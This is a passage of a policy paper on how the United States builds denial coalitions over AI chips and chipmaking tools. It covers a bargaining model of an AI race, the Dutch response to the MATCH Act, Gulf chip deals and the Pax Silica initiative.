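The cases do not explain why a state should believe that the leader will keep sharing after the bargain is made. Stafford and Trager examine this question in a mathematical model of two states pursuing transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. The leader starts with more knowledge than the laggard.

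In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of one unit. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the most advanced state has a small chance of being the breakthrough, which ends the race. Until then, states benefit from what they know, and a leader earns more from knowledge that its rival lacks.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends and both do what they would have done without it, which may be to race to the finish.

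The laggard gives up its chance of winning and receives knowledge without paying for research or suffering accidents of its own. A simplified version of the model makes the condition clearer. Let p be the laggard's chance of winning a race, T the difference between winning and losing, and S what the laggard gains from the deal in shared knowledge, saved research and avoided accidents. The laggard accepts if:

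pT ≤ S

The leader has to prefer sharing as well. Let L be what it loses by sharing its discoveries, after subtracting the accidents it avoids when the laggard stops research. The leader keeps its promise if:

pT ≥ L

Both conditions hold only when pT lies between L and S. Suppose T is 100, S is 25 and L is 10. A laggard one discovery behind, with a 35% chance of winning, has a pT of 35 and prefers to race. At two discoveries behind, its chance falls to 18%, pT is 18 and both states accept the deal. At three behind, its chance is 8%, pT is 8 and the leader stops sharing because the risk of losing the race is too small to justify it.

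Stafford and Trager find the same pattern in one of their calculations, where the deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. They call this the Goldilocks effect. In that example, making losing less harmful rules out the deal at any gap, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. The effect doesn't always occur. If the benefits of ordinary discoveries are small, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without being offered anything. If accidents are harmful enough (L is then zero or less), the leader will share however far ahead it is.

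In the model, cash can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research but keeps its own discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and start racing while it still has a chance, and the leader, expecting that, may never agree to pay. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. This advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is likely to be far off. Under other conditions, cash works and sharing does not.

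A deal that trades technology for restraint can still work when one side keeps some secrets. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do hidden research, and in another, the leader can hide its discoveries. Some agreements that would have worked with full information then fail, but others remain possible, for instance when the breakthrough is distant or an accident would do great harm. When the leader can hide its discoveries, it shares one piece of technology on a fixed schedule, because the laggard can't check whether it should be getting more.

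The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been cited as a real example of rewarding restraint with access to technology, because some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough behind to accept civilian help instead. The comparison to a two-state case is loose because nuclear weapons already existed when the treaty was signed in 1968, the treaty covers many states, and security guarantees also influenced which states gave up nuclear weapons.

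The model's solution also conflicts with the usual purpose of a denial coalition. The leader's promise is believable because the laggard can resume racing, but that ability is also the danger described by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow. The promise also lasts only until the breakthrough. In the model, neither state can act after that, so it doesn't explain why a leader that had won would keep sharing.

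A third-party state in a denial coalition faces a different choice from the laggard's. It may have no hope of winning the race itself, and its alternative to cooperating is to sell to a target that might win. A sender could cut off such a state's access without provoking a new competitor, so only the value of the state's exports, or the sender's need for its help, would make the promise of access believable.

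## States that supply chipmaking tools

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition machines cover the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating over the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. A fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to make an advanced chip and needs all three types of machine to do it. Most of the best machines come from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Washington can't deny China the full set unless the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate or it finds a way to restrict their companies itself.

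The two allies don't have equal leverage, because China has progressed much further with some tools than with others. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* estimates that China produces about 1% of the lithography machines it needs. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the frontier, though Chinese makers couldn't produce enough of them quickly.

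| Tool | Main suppliers outside China | China's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | About 1% of its needs |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Near the frontier, limited output |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Near the frontier, limited output |

If Japan withheld its etching machines, Chinese fabs would probably lose some output while domestic toolmakers caught up. If ASML's machines stopped working, advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

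ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure. Chinese fabs turned to older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and learned to draw finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. This process is slower and wastes more chips, but it is how Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in China.

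CSIS puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27%, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, cites a Politico figure of nearly a third. The higher figure probably covers only machine sales, which ASML's results break down by region. Machines bring in about three-quarters of its revenue, and the rest comes mostly from servicing and upgrades. If Chinese customers bought 33% of the machines but only 9% of the rest, their share of the total would be 27%. That makes 27% the better measure of how much ASML depended on China in 2025. By December 2026 the share was about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Tokyo Electron depended on China more heavily, for roughly 40% of its sales in the year to March 2025.

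### How the foreign direct product rule works

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country's own territory, but the foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some goods that never enter American territory. If a company in Taiwan builds an etching machine and wants to ship it to a fab in Shanghai, its lawyers have to go through four steps to find out whether the company needs an American licence.

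The US foreign direct product rule applies to a machine made abroad only if the rule covers that kind of machine and the machine has a link to the United States. The link may be American technology or software used in the design, or factory equipment that is itself a product of American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added another link, through components such as chips that could not have been made without American technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses American tools, so few machines lack this link.

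The third step is to check where the tool is going. Each version of the rule covers particular combinations of goods, places and customers, so the same machine could go to a fab in Germany without an American licence. The December 2024 rule covers tools going to China and is stricter for those going to certain named fabs. The last step is to check which country the tool ships from. The rule exempted tools shipped from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the grounds that their own controls were comparable. Toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption.

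The exemption is a benefit of coalition membership. A Dutch company deals only with Dutch licensing officials, while a South Korean one may have to wait for an answer from Washington. The exemption costs the United States nothing and can be withdrawn, so it looks better designed than the easier licences Washington offered countries outside CoCom in the 1980s. But Washington granted it while both allies were still letting their companies do things that American companies could not. An ally that already has the exemption gains nothing by tightening its controls unless it thinks Washington might take the exemption away.

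### What the Dutch and Japanese controls left out

After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it needed the other two suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands, to do the same. The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines followed in September. According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), the Dutch government criticised the American restrictions that year, introduced its own anyway, and has tightened them several times since.

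Those controls left two gaps. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) points out that allied companies can still sell Chinese customers older lithography machines that can make AI chips. They can also service machines already in China, including models they can no longer sell there. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this at fabs that make advanced chips.

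IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year as the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue at risk in China, compared with up to $9 billion for all its Chinese sales. Servicing there would then be about 2–5% of ASML's total revenue, so ChinaTalk's figure for allied companies, as much as 25% of income, is much too high for ASML. The Dutch could therefore close the servicing gap at far less cost than the gap in equipment sales. China would find servicing restrictions harder to cope with than sales restrictions, because they affect machines that Chinese fabs already depend on.

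Neither gap has closed since, partly because Washington stopped pressing other governments to close them. ChinaTalk notes that the United States has not substantively changed its own controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost officials who negotiated the earlier deals.

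### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, numbered H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. The March draft of the House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains two sets of restrictions that would apply to China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran.

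The first set covers chokepoint tools anywhere in those countries. A tool counts as a chokepoint if none of those countries produces it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance. It must also include tools that make the vertical connections between stacked memory chips, etch at very low temperatures, or deposit cobalt. Exporters would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

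The second set covers almost everything that certain facilities might buy. These facilities include any fab in China that makes advanced chips, and any facility that has ever belonged to Huawei, to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or Hua Hong, or to a Chinese toolmaker. Facilities belonging to companies that have joint ventures or technology-sharing agreements with these firms also count. No company could sell such a facility a foreign-made item with any controlled American content, or service equipment there. The draft defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Both sets exempt existing fabs that foreign companies own and run in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

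The Commerce Department can currently decide case by case whether restrictions on a blacklisted firm apply to its subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that a bill in Congress would end this discretion, so the restrictions would automatically cover a subsidiary created next year under a new name.

Allied governments would have to match these restrictions by a deadline. The House draft puts the Commerce and State Departments in charge, and the table gives its timetable.

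| Time after enactment | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start talks with allies that make chipmaking tools |
| 60 days | List the tools and facilities covered |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and the allies that haven't matched |
| 150 days | Certify that every ally has matched, or extend American controls to tools from those that haven't |
| Up to 240 days | Do the same later, if officials use a single waiver |
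| 5 years | The act expires |

To use the waiver, officials would have to certify that an ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards matching. If the ally fails to match, officials could claim control over its tools directly, through rules like the one described above, or restrict the use of American components in them. ASML would find the second method hard to evade because its subsidiary Cymer, which makes light sources for its machines, is based in California.

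An ally that later adopts matching controls can get the American controls lifted, but officials must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. This corrects the main weakness of the 2024 exemption, because an ally would have to keep its controls in place to keep the benefit. The arrangement resembles the renewable exceptions for buyers of Iranian oil.

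As drafted in March, the bill would last five years, though ChinaTalk describes it as a nearly permanent limit on future presidents. It would constrain the current administration and part of the next, but a Chinese fab could plan around a five-year term by stockpiling parts.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. That version would require officials to certify their reasons if they decided that any tool or company named in the bill didn't qualify (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

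The Senate version puts slightly more stress on rewards. It requires the 90-day briefing to assess "positive incentives" for allies, while the House draft refers only to "incentives". ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance. Both only require officials to report on rewards, but make the penalty compulsory. Congress would be relying on a threat to keep an ally that supplies a chokepoint in the coalition, and such an ally has more bargaining power than almost any other member.

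### The Dutch rejection and the defence bill

The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always approves. A press report from July, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), said senators would add it to their version of the act, along with two bills on AI chips. That made its passage much more likely, and the Dutch government has since concentrated on getting it removed from the act.

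The Dutch government had formally rejected the US MATCH Act by 18 November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The next day ten members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

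Other Europeans have offered support, mostly in general terms. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation. President Macron, speaking beside the Dutch prime minister on 2 December, said Europe should show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, though Chen notes that he didn't name Washington. A European official quoted in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) said the White House had responded to EU complaints only by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

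By 8 December the bill's prospects were unclear, and IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington for two days of talks. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. But IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Banks saying that export-control legislation from several colleagues, including the MATCH Act's lead Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, was already "baked into" the defence bill.

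### Profit, sovereignty and fear of China

Early argues that allies keep trading when they have a lot at stake, so one would expect a commercial motive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China (quoted in Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (cited by 葉).

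Earlier Dutch cooperation is weaker evidence against this commercial explanation than it seems, because the Netherlands has never had to accept a loss as large as the MATCH Act would bring. The 2019 decision closed a market that ASML had never served, and the 2023 controls still let Chinese companies buy billions of dollars' worth of other machines. However, if the government's motives were purely commercial, it should have become easier to persuade as China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 27% to about a fifth, but its position hardened.

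The Dutch government gives sovereignty as its main reason for opposing the MATCH Act. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by Stanciuc, said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". This fits what happened in 2023, when the Dutch objected to American restrictions and then adopted their own. It is also close to the European position on the Helms-Burton Act. However, Sjoerdsma also complains that the bill covers technologies that cannot be used to make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). This suggests that sovereignty is not the government's only concern.

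Gallego's proposed amendments might help to show whether a government's opposition is mainly about sales or sovereignty. If Congress shortened the list of tools but kept the deadline and the threat, the government should soften its opposition only if it cared mainly about sales.

The third possible motive is fear of Chinese retaliation, which the Dutch recently faced in a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other goods. At the end of September 2025, as the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia. CSIS attributes this partly to American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packages most of the company's chips. The resulting shortage forced Honda to shut down production in Mexico.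 The Dutch government suspended its order in November, and Washington postponed the ownership rule.

The Dutch had therefore suffered retaliation for a step connected with a rule that Washington then shelved. In the compliance model, the episode raises a government's estimate of R, the target's retaliation, and lowers its confidence that the sender will maintain its policy. This is only one case, though, and the Dutch also had their own concerns about how the company was being run.

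China has since made retaliation easier. In April 2026 it issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which according to CSIS combine its existing export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML can decline a new order without breaking a contract, but if the United States banned servicing, ASML would have to break either American or Chinese rules for any machines it had already agreed to maintain.

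Fear of Chinese retaliation may also explain why the Dutch prefer open opposition to quiet cooperation. If Washington imposed the controls and ASML obeyed, the company would lose its Chinese sales whether or not its government had agreed. But if the government refused to endorse the ban, it could tell Beijing that the decision was American and hope for milder retaliation. CSIS doubts this would work and expects American action against a single EU member to expose the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation anyway.

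The compliance model shows why the Dutch intend to ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passes. In the earlier version, a state that defected lost a member benefit and also risked a penalty. Here the benefit is exemption from American controls and the penalty is their imposition, so they shouldn't be counted twice. Dropping the benefit and using the same illustrative values, the condition for an open refusal is:

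2 + 15k ≥ 14

The state complies only if k, the chance that Washington carries out its threat, is at least 0.8. The bill would raise k by requiring officials to issue the controls, but it can't make them investigate every service visit. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the bare minimum. A White House that wants good relations with Beijing and describes the bill as the work of Congress gives the Dutch some reason to hope that k would stay well below 0.8.

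Commercial interest probably limits what the Dutch will concede, since they have yet to accept a control that cost ASML a large part of its business. Sovereignty better explains why they have refused so publicly. Fear of China is the hardest motive to establish, because a government that feels it has good reason not to admit it.

### The case for compelling allies

The bill's supporters argue that the United States has spent enough time trying to persuade its allies. American officials began working with the Dutch on lithography in 2018, and eight years later Chinese fabs are still buying allied machines and having them serviced. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts complains that allied companies are supplying the tools that American companies may not sell. This also weakens American resolve, because American toolmakers have less reason to accept restrictions if the rules only shift sales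 to Tokyo Electron.

CNAS makes the stronger argument that the allies face a coordination problem. Controls work only if every supplier applies them, and no government wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A Dutch company that stops selling immersion machines does not want Nikon to take the orders. A common deadline would address this by making the suppliers move together. In the model, it protects V, the security gain from complying.

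CNAS concedes that the diplomatic damage is real but thinks it unlikely to break alliances that have survived worse disputes. ChinaTalk agrees that threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO were much more serious. It also distinguishes the MATCH Act from the 1982 pipeline dispute, because European governments regarded Soviet gas as a matter of national security, whereas the act threatens the revenue of particular companies. The Dutch would dispute that distinction, since Sjoerdsma describes Europe's position in semiconductors as part of the same national interest.

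The MATCH Act's effect would depend mostly on servicing. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that ending servicing could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within one year.

ChinaTalk is more cautious. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese, often working for local subcontractors, and would still be there if the two companies left. Getting parts would be the greater problem. A lithography machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop those deliveries. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might make a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copies of other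 parts. A gradual decline in output therefore seems more likely than a sudden halt, though a decline would still be a success for a coalition that only wants to stay ahead.

### The case against

CSIS thinks that an American mandate would damage the cooperation it is meant to extend. The Netherlands and Japan have so far restricted their toolmakers quietly, partly to avoid provoking China, and a public mandate would make that impossible. It would also come alongside tariffs on European goods, and allies might fear that Washington would withhold weapons or intelligence if they refused. The two allies already resent that Nvidia is still allowed to sell some American chips to China. CNAS, which supports the bill, accepts that this makes it harder to ask them to give up revenue.

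No study has measured how much trust a sender loses by using such threats, so this objection is difficult to weigh. The nearest evidence comes from secondary sanctions. Targeted companies usually obeyed, but their governments started looking for ways to depend less on the dollar. ASML's customers and suppliers could similarly try to redesign lithography scanners to avoid American parts, although that would take many years because the machines are so complicated.

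The second objection is legal. CSIS says that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control goods not already listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, without lengthy legislation. This seems too strong, because in 2023 both governments controlled tools beyond the Wassenaar lists by changing their own regulations. Speed is a more convincing problem. After the January 2023 agreement, Japan's controls took about 180 days to come into force and the Dutch ones about 220. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one, so the bill's timetable is feasible for a willing government only if Washington grants the waiver. The EU adds a further difficulty, because its members enforce their own export controls and no central authority can enforce a common rule.

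CSIS also argues that the bill would speed up Chinese substitution. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, agrees, though his company has an obvious interest in making this argument. In December 2025 China began requiring its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. Critics cited by IO+ warn that Chinese companies could also take apart the machines they already have and copy them.

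But China adopted its domestic purchasing rule before the MATCH Act was introduced, and it has been subsidising toolmakers for more than a decade. CNAS argues that the present arrangement also helps substitution, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign staff who install and service the machines. Neither side estimates how much faster China would catch up under a full ban, which is the relevant question. China still makes only about 1% of the lithography machines it needs, so it can't yet replace foreign ones, and a ban would do the most harm if it came soon.

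CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, arguing that the United States should sell China more critical technology because a supplier keeps its leverage only while the customer still needs it. That advice suits a government that wants concessions, but it is much less useful to one that wants to stay ahead in technology, because the machines keep producing chips whether or not anyone uses the leverage.

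The bill could raise memory-chip prices for the coalition's own members. CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory-chip makers, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and memory is in short supply because AI data centres use so much of it. Prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS warns that reducing the two companies' output would raise them further, for American and European buyers as well as Chinese ones. The bill exempts the fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix own in China, which would limit the damage, but the shortage gives other industries a reason to side with ASML.

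## States that buy and host AI chips

Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states matter to the coalition because they buy American AI chips or provide the land, power and buildings for data centres that use them, whereas the Netherlands and Japan make machines that China can't yet replace. The buyers and hosts want the technology themselves, so access to it is the natural reward for restraint.

These states can undermine the coalition by letting traders re-export chips to China or by letting data centres rent compute to Chinese firms. Renting is probably the harder business to give up, because a data centre keeps its chips and charges for them every hour, while a smuggler sells each chip only once. A centre that rented out 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips 70% of the time at $2 an hour each would earn about $123 million a year. If Chinese customers paid 20% more because they had fewer alternatives, serving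 them would add about $25 million a year without any chips leaving the country.

The chips that reward a state for complying are the same chips it can profit from by defecting, so giving it access can backfire, as in the compliance model. Since 2024 the US government has tried to limit this problem by controlling how many chips a country gets, who runs them and which customers they serve.

### The tiered rule of January 2025

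In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set the terms of every country's access to AI chips in advance. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought chips without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could have bought almost none. Most other countries would have had a quota.

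The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. TPP, the measure US regulations use, is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Small buyers could take up to about 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota. American cloud companies with a general authorisation could also build outside it, as long as they put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one quota country.

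This was a club benefit with published terms. Every government in the middle group could see what it would gain from an agreement, and any that held out for a special deal had to ask for an exception to a public rule. But the ranking caused offence. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle group, and Washington later wanted all five as partners.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US partners protested at the time, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. No country was ever subject to a quota, so the episode is evidence of how governments react to being ranked, but it provides almost no evidence about whether quotas would have kept chips out of China.

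### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf

The United States has mostly dealt with Gulf states through individual bargains. The first involved G42, an Emirati technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials and members of Congress worried about its ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. That December G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings.

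Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a security assurance agreement worked out in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. In December 2024 Axios reported that Washington had licensed chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates. Microsoft had to keep out anyone who was on the US export blacklist or came from a country under a US arms embargo.

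G42 began dropping its Chinese suppliers after Washington had started requiring licences but before Microsoft invested. The company may have acted to get the chips, the investment or both. The order of events can't establish whether the threat or the reward had more influence, and the same is true of the easier licences of the 1980s.

The bargains grew much larger when President Trump visited the region in May 2025. Reuters described a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The Emirates promised to align its national security rules with Washington's, including protections against diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

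| Arrangement | Quantity | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the Emirates, licences from the Biden years | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | In place by late 2025 |
| Microsoft in the Emirates, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed |
| Emirates as a whole, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 top chips a year | Preliminary understanding |
| G42, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |
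| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |

The rows use different chips, so they can't be added up. The A100, an old model, has less than a third of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so Microsoft's September licences were equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. The GB300 is several times faster than an H100. Even so, G42's authorisation of November 2025 covered only about a third of what the May understanding would have given it in one year. The department attached security and reporting requirements to that authorisation and to the one for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

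Releasing the chips in stages is good design, because the Emirates still has most of the reward to lose. It is less reassuring that the timing seems to have depended on investment. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the United States issued the first licences under the new understanding once the Emirates had firm plans for matching investment there. If investment earns the next shipment, a government has less reason to think that careful policing does. Washington may also find it harder to refuse a licence when billions of dollars of American construction depend on the relationship.

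American companies were to run most of the chips in the Emirates. This makes diversion easier to detect and punish, because Microsoft is subject to American courts and has a worldwide business to protect. It also makes the chips a smaller reward, since a government that wants its own AI industry will value chips controlled by a foreign company less than chips it controls itself.

G42 was also unusually easy to bargain with. The Emirates' earlier trade with Iran ran through many Dubai merchants whom the federation was reluctant to confront, whereas G42's chairman is one of the state's top leaders. A deal with him is decent evidence that the Emirati leadership wanted American chips more than Chinese equipment, but poor evidence that the federation would police small traders handling the same chips.

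### Alignment clauses in trade agreements

The United States has also offered tariff relief in exchange for restraint. On 26 October 2025 it signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that set their tariff rate at 19% and exempted some goods. Malaysia agreed to align with unilateral US export controls and to ensure that its companies did not undermine them or fill the gap left by American suppliers. Cambodia accepted similar language. Malaysia also agreed that when the United States restricted imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia would adopt a measure of equivalent effect or negotiate a timetable for one. The United States could end the agreement and restore the old tariffs if Malaysia made a new trade deal with a country that threatened essential US interests.

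Malaysia's promises were the broadest that any chip-hosting state has made on paper. It agreed to follow whatever controls Washington had in force, in return for relief from a tariff that was only a few months old. CoCom members, by contrast, agreed to a common list that they had helped to write.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had not yet ratified its agreement, and news reports in March quoted its trade minister as calling the deal null and void. The clause is therefore best treated as evidence of what Washington wanted. Cambodia's position is less clear, but the country hosts few AI data centres, so its clause matters little for chips.

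Washington does not seem to have relied on the promise either. In November 2026 it put Malaysia under a new licence requirement, which it would have had less reason to do if Malaysia had been applying American controls itself. A tariff on the whole country was also a poor match for the problem, because it would have hurt furniture and glove makers, who have no say in whether a data centre rents to a Chinese developer.

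### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's attempt to bring suppliers, buyers and hosts into one group. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the Emirates. Seven is the safer figure because, according to MeriTalk, the State Department named the same seven states when Qatar became the eighth member on 12 January 2026.

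Pax Silica grew quickly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine new parties had signed by the June summit in Washington. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces that the Commission signed for the EU as a whole. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

Members of Pax Silica promised very little in its declaration. The full text appears with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same wording. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "seek", but they list no goods to withhold, set no penalties and provide no way to expel a member. On restraint, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their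 respective policies, which leaves each government with its own policy. On access, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology at every level. The Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act, five months after the EU joined, suggests that signing does little to commit a member to American controls.

On 15 November 2026 Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports on the State Department's release. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology covers goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capability whose theft or illicit transfer could give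 a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks and energy systems.

The ten also called for stronger enforcement of national policies on sensitive technology and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". This is some progress for a denial coalition, since governments can't enforce a rule together until they agree on what it covers. But the baseline is a political commitment, so a member that ignored it would break no law. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the signatories left open how they would implement the baseline.

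The initiative has little money attached to it. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, or about $10 million for each signatory counted in August. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Microsoft alone has put its planned spending in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029 at $15.2 billion.

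A smaller project looks better suited to holding a coalition together. In August the department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. It would attach cryptographic proof to shipments, use AI to compare manifests with customs declarations, and speed qualifying cargo through. The department proposed up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of zero. In the model, a system like this raises q, the chance of detecting defection, and gives honest traders faster clearance that cheats can't get. It would do nothing about chips that stay in a data centre while Chinese customers use them remotely.

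Any benefits members receive beyond this are hard to distinguish from what they would have received anyway. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some commentators saw the group as a club whose members could enforce semiconductor chokepoints, while the State Department consistently presented it as being more about AI than chips. Jacob Helberg, the official who designed it, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A government with that aim gains from every sale, which makes its offer of access more believable but its threat to cut off a large customer less so, because the customer might turn to Huawei.

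Joining can bring criticism from China and protests at home. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an exclusive circle and blockading the AI supply chain, although the San Francisco text doesn't name China. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government has to weigh its own voters as well as Beijing and Washington, but the simple compliance model doesn't include voters.

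### The November 2026 rule

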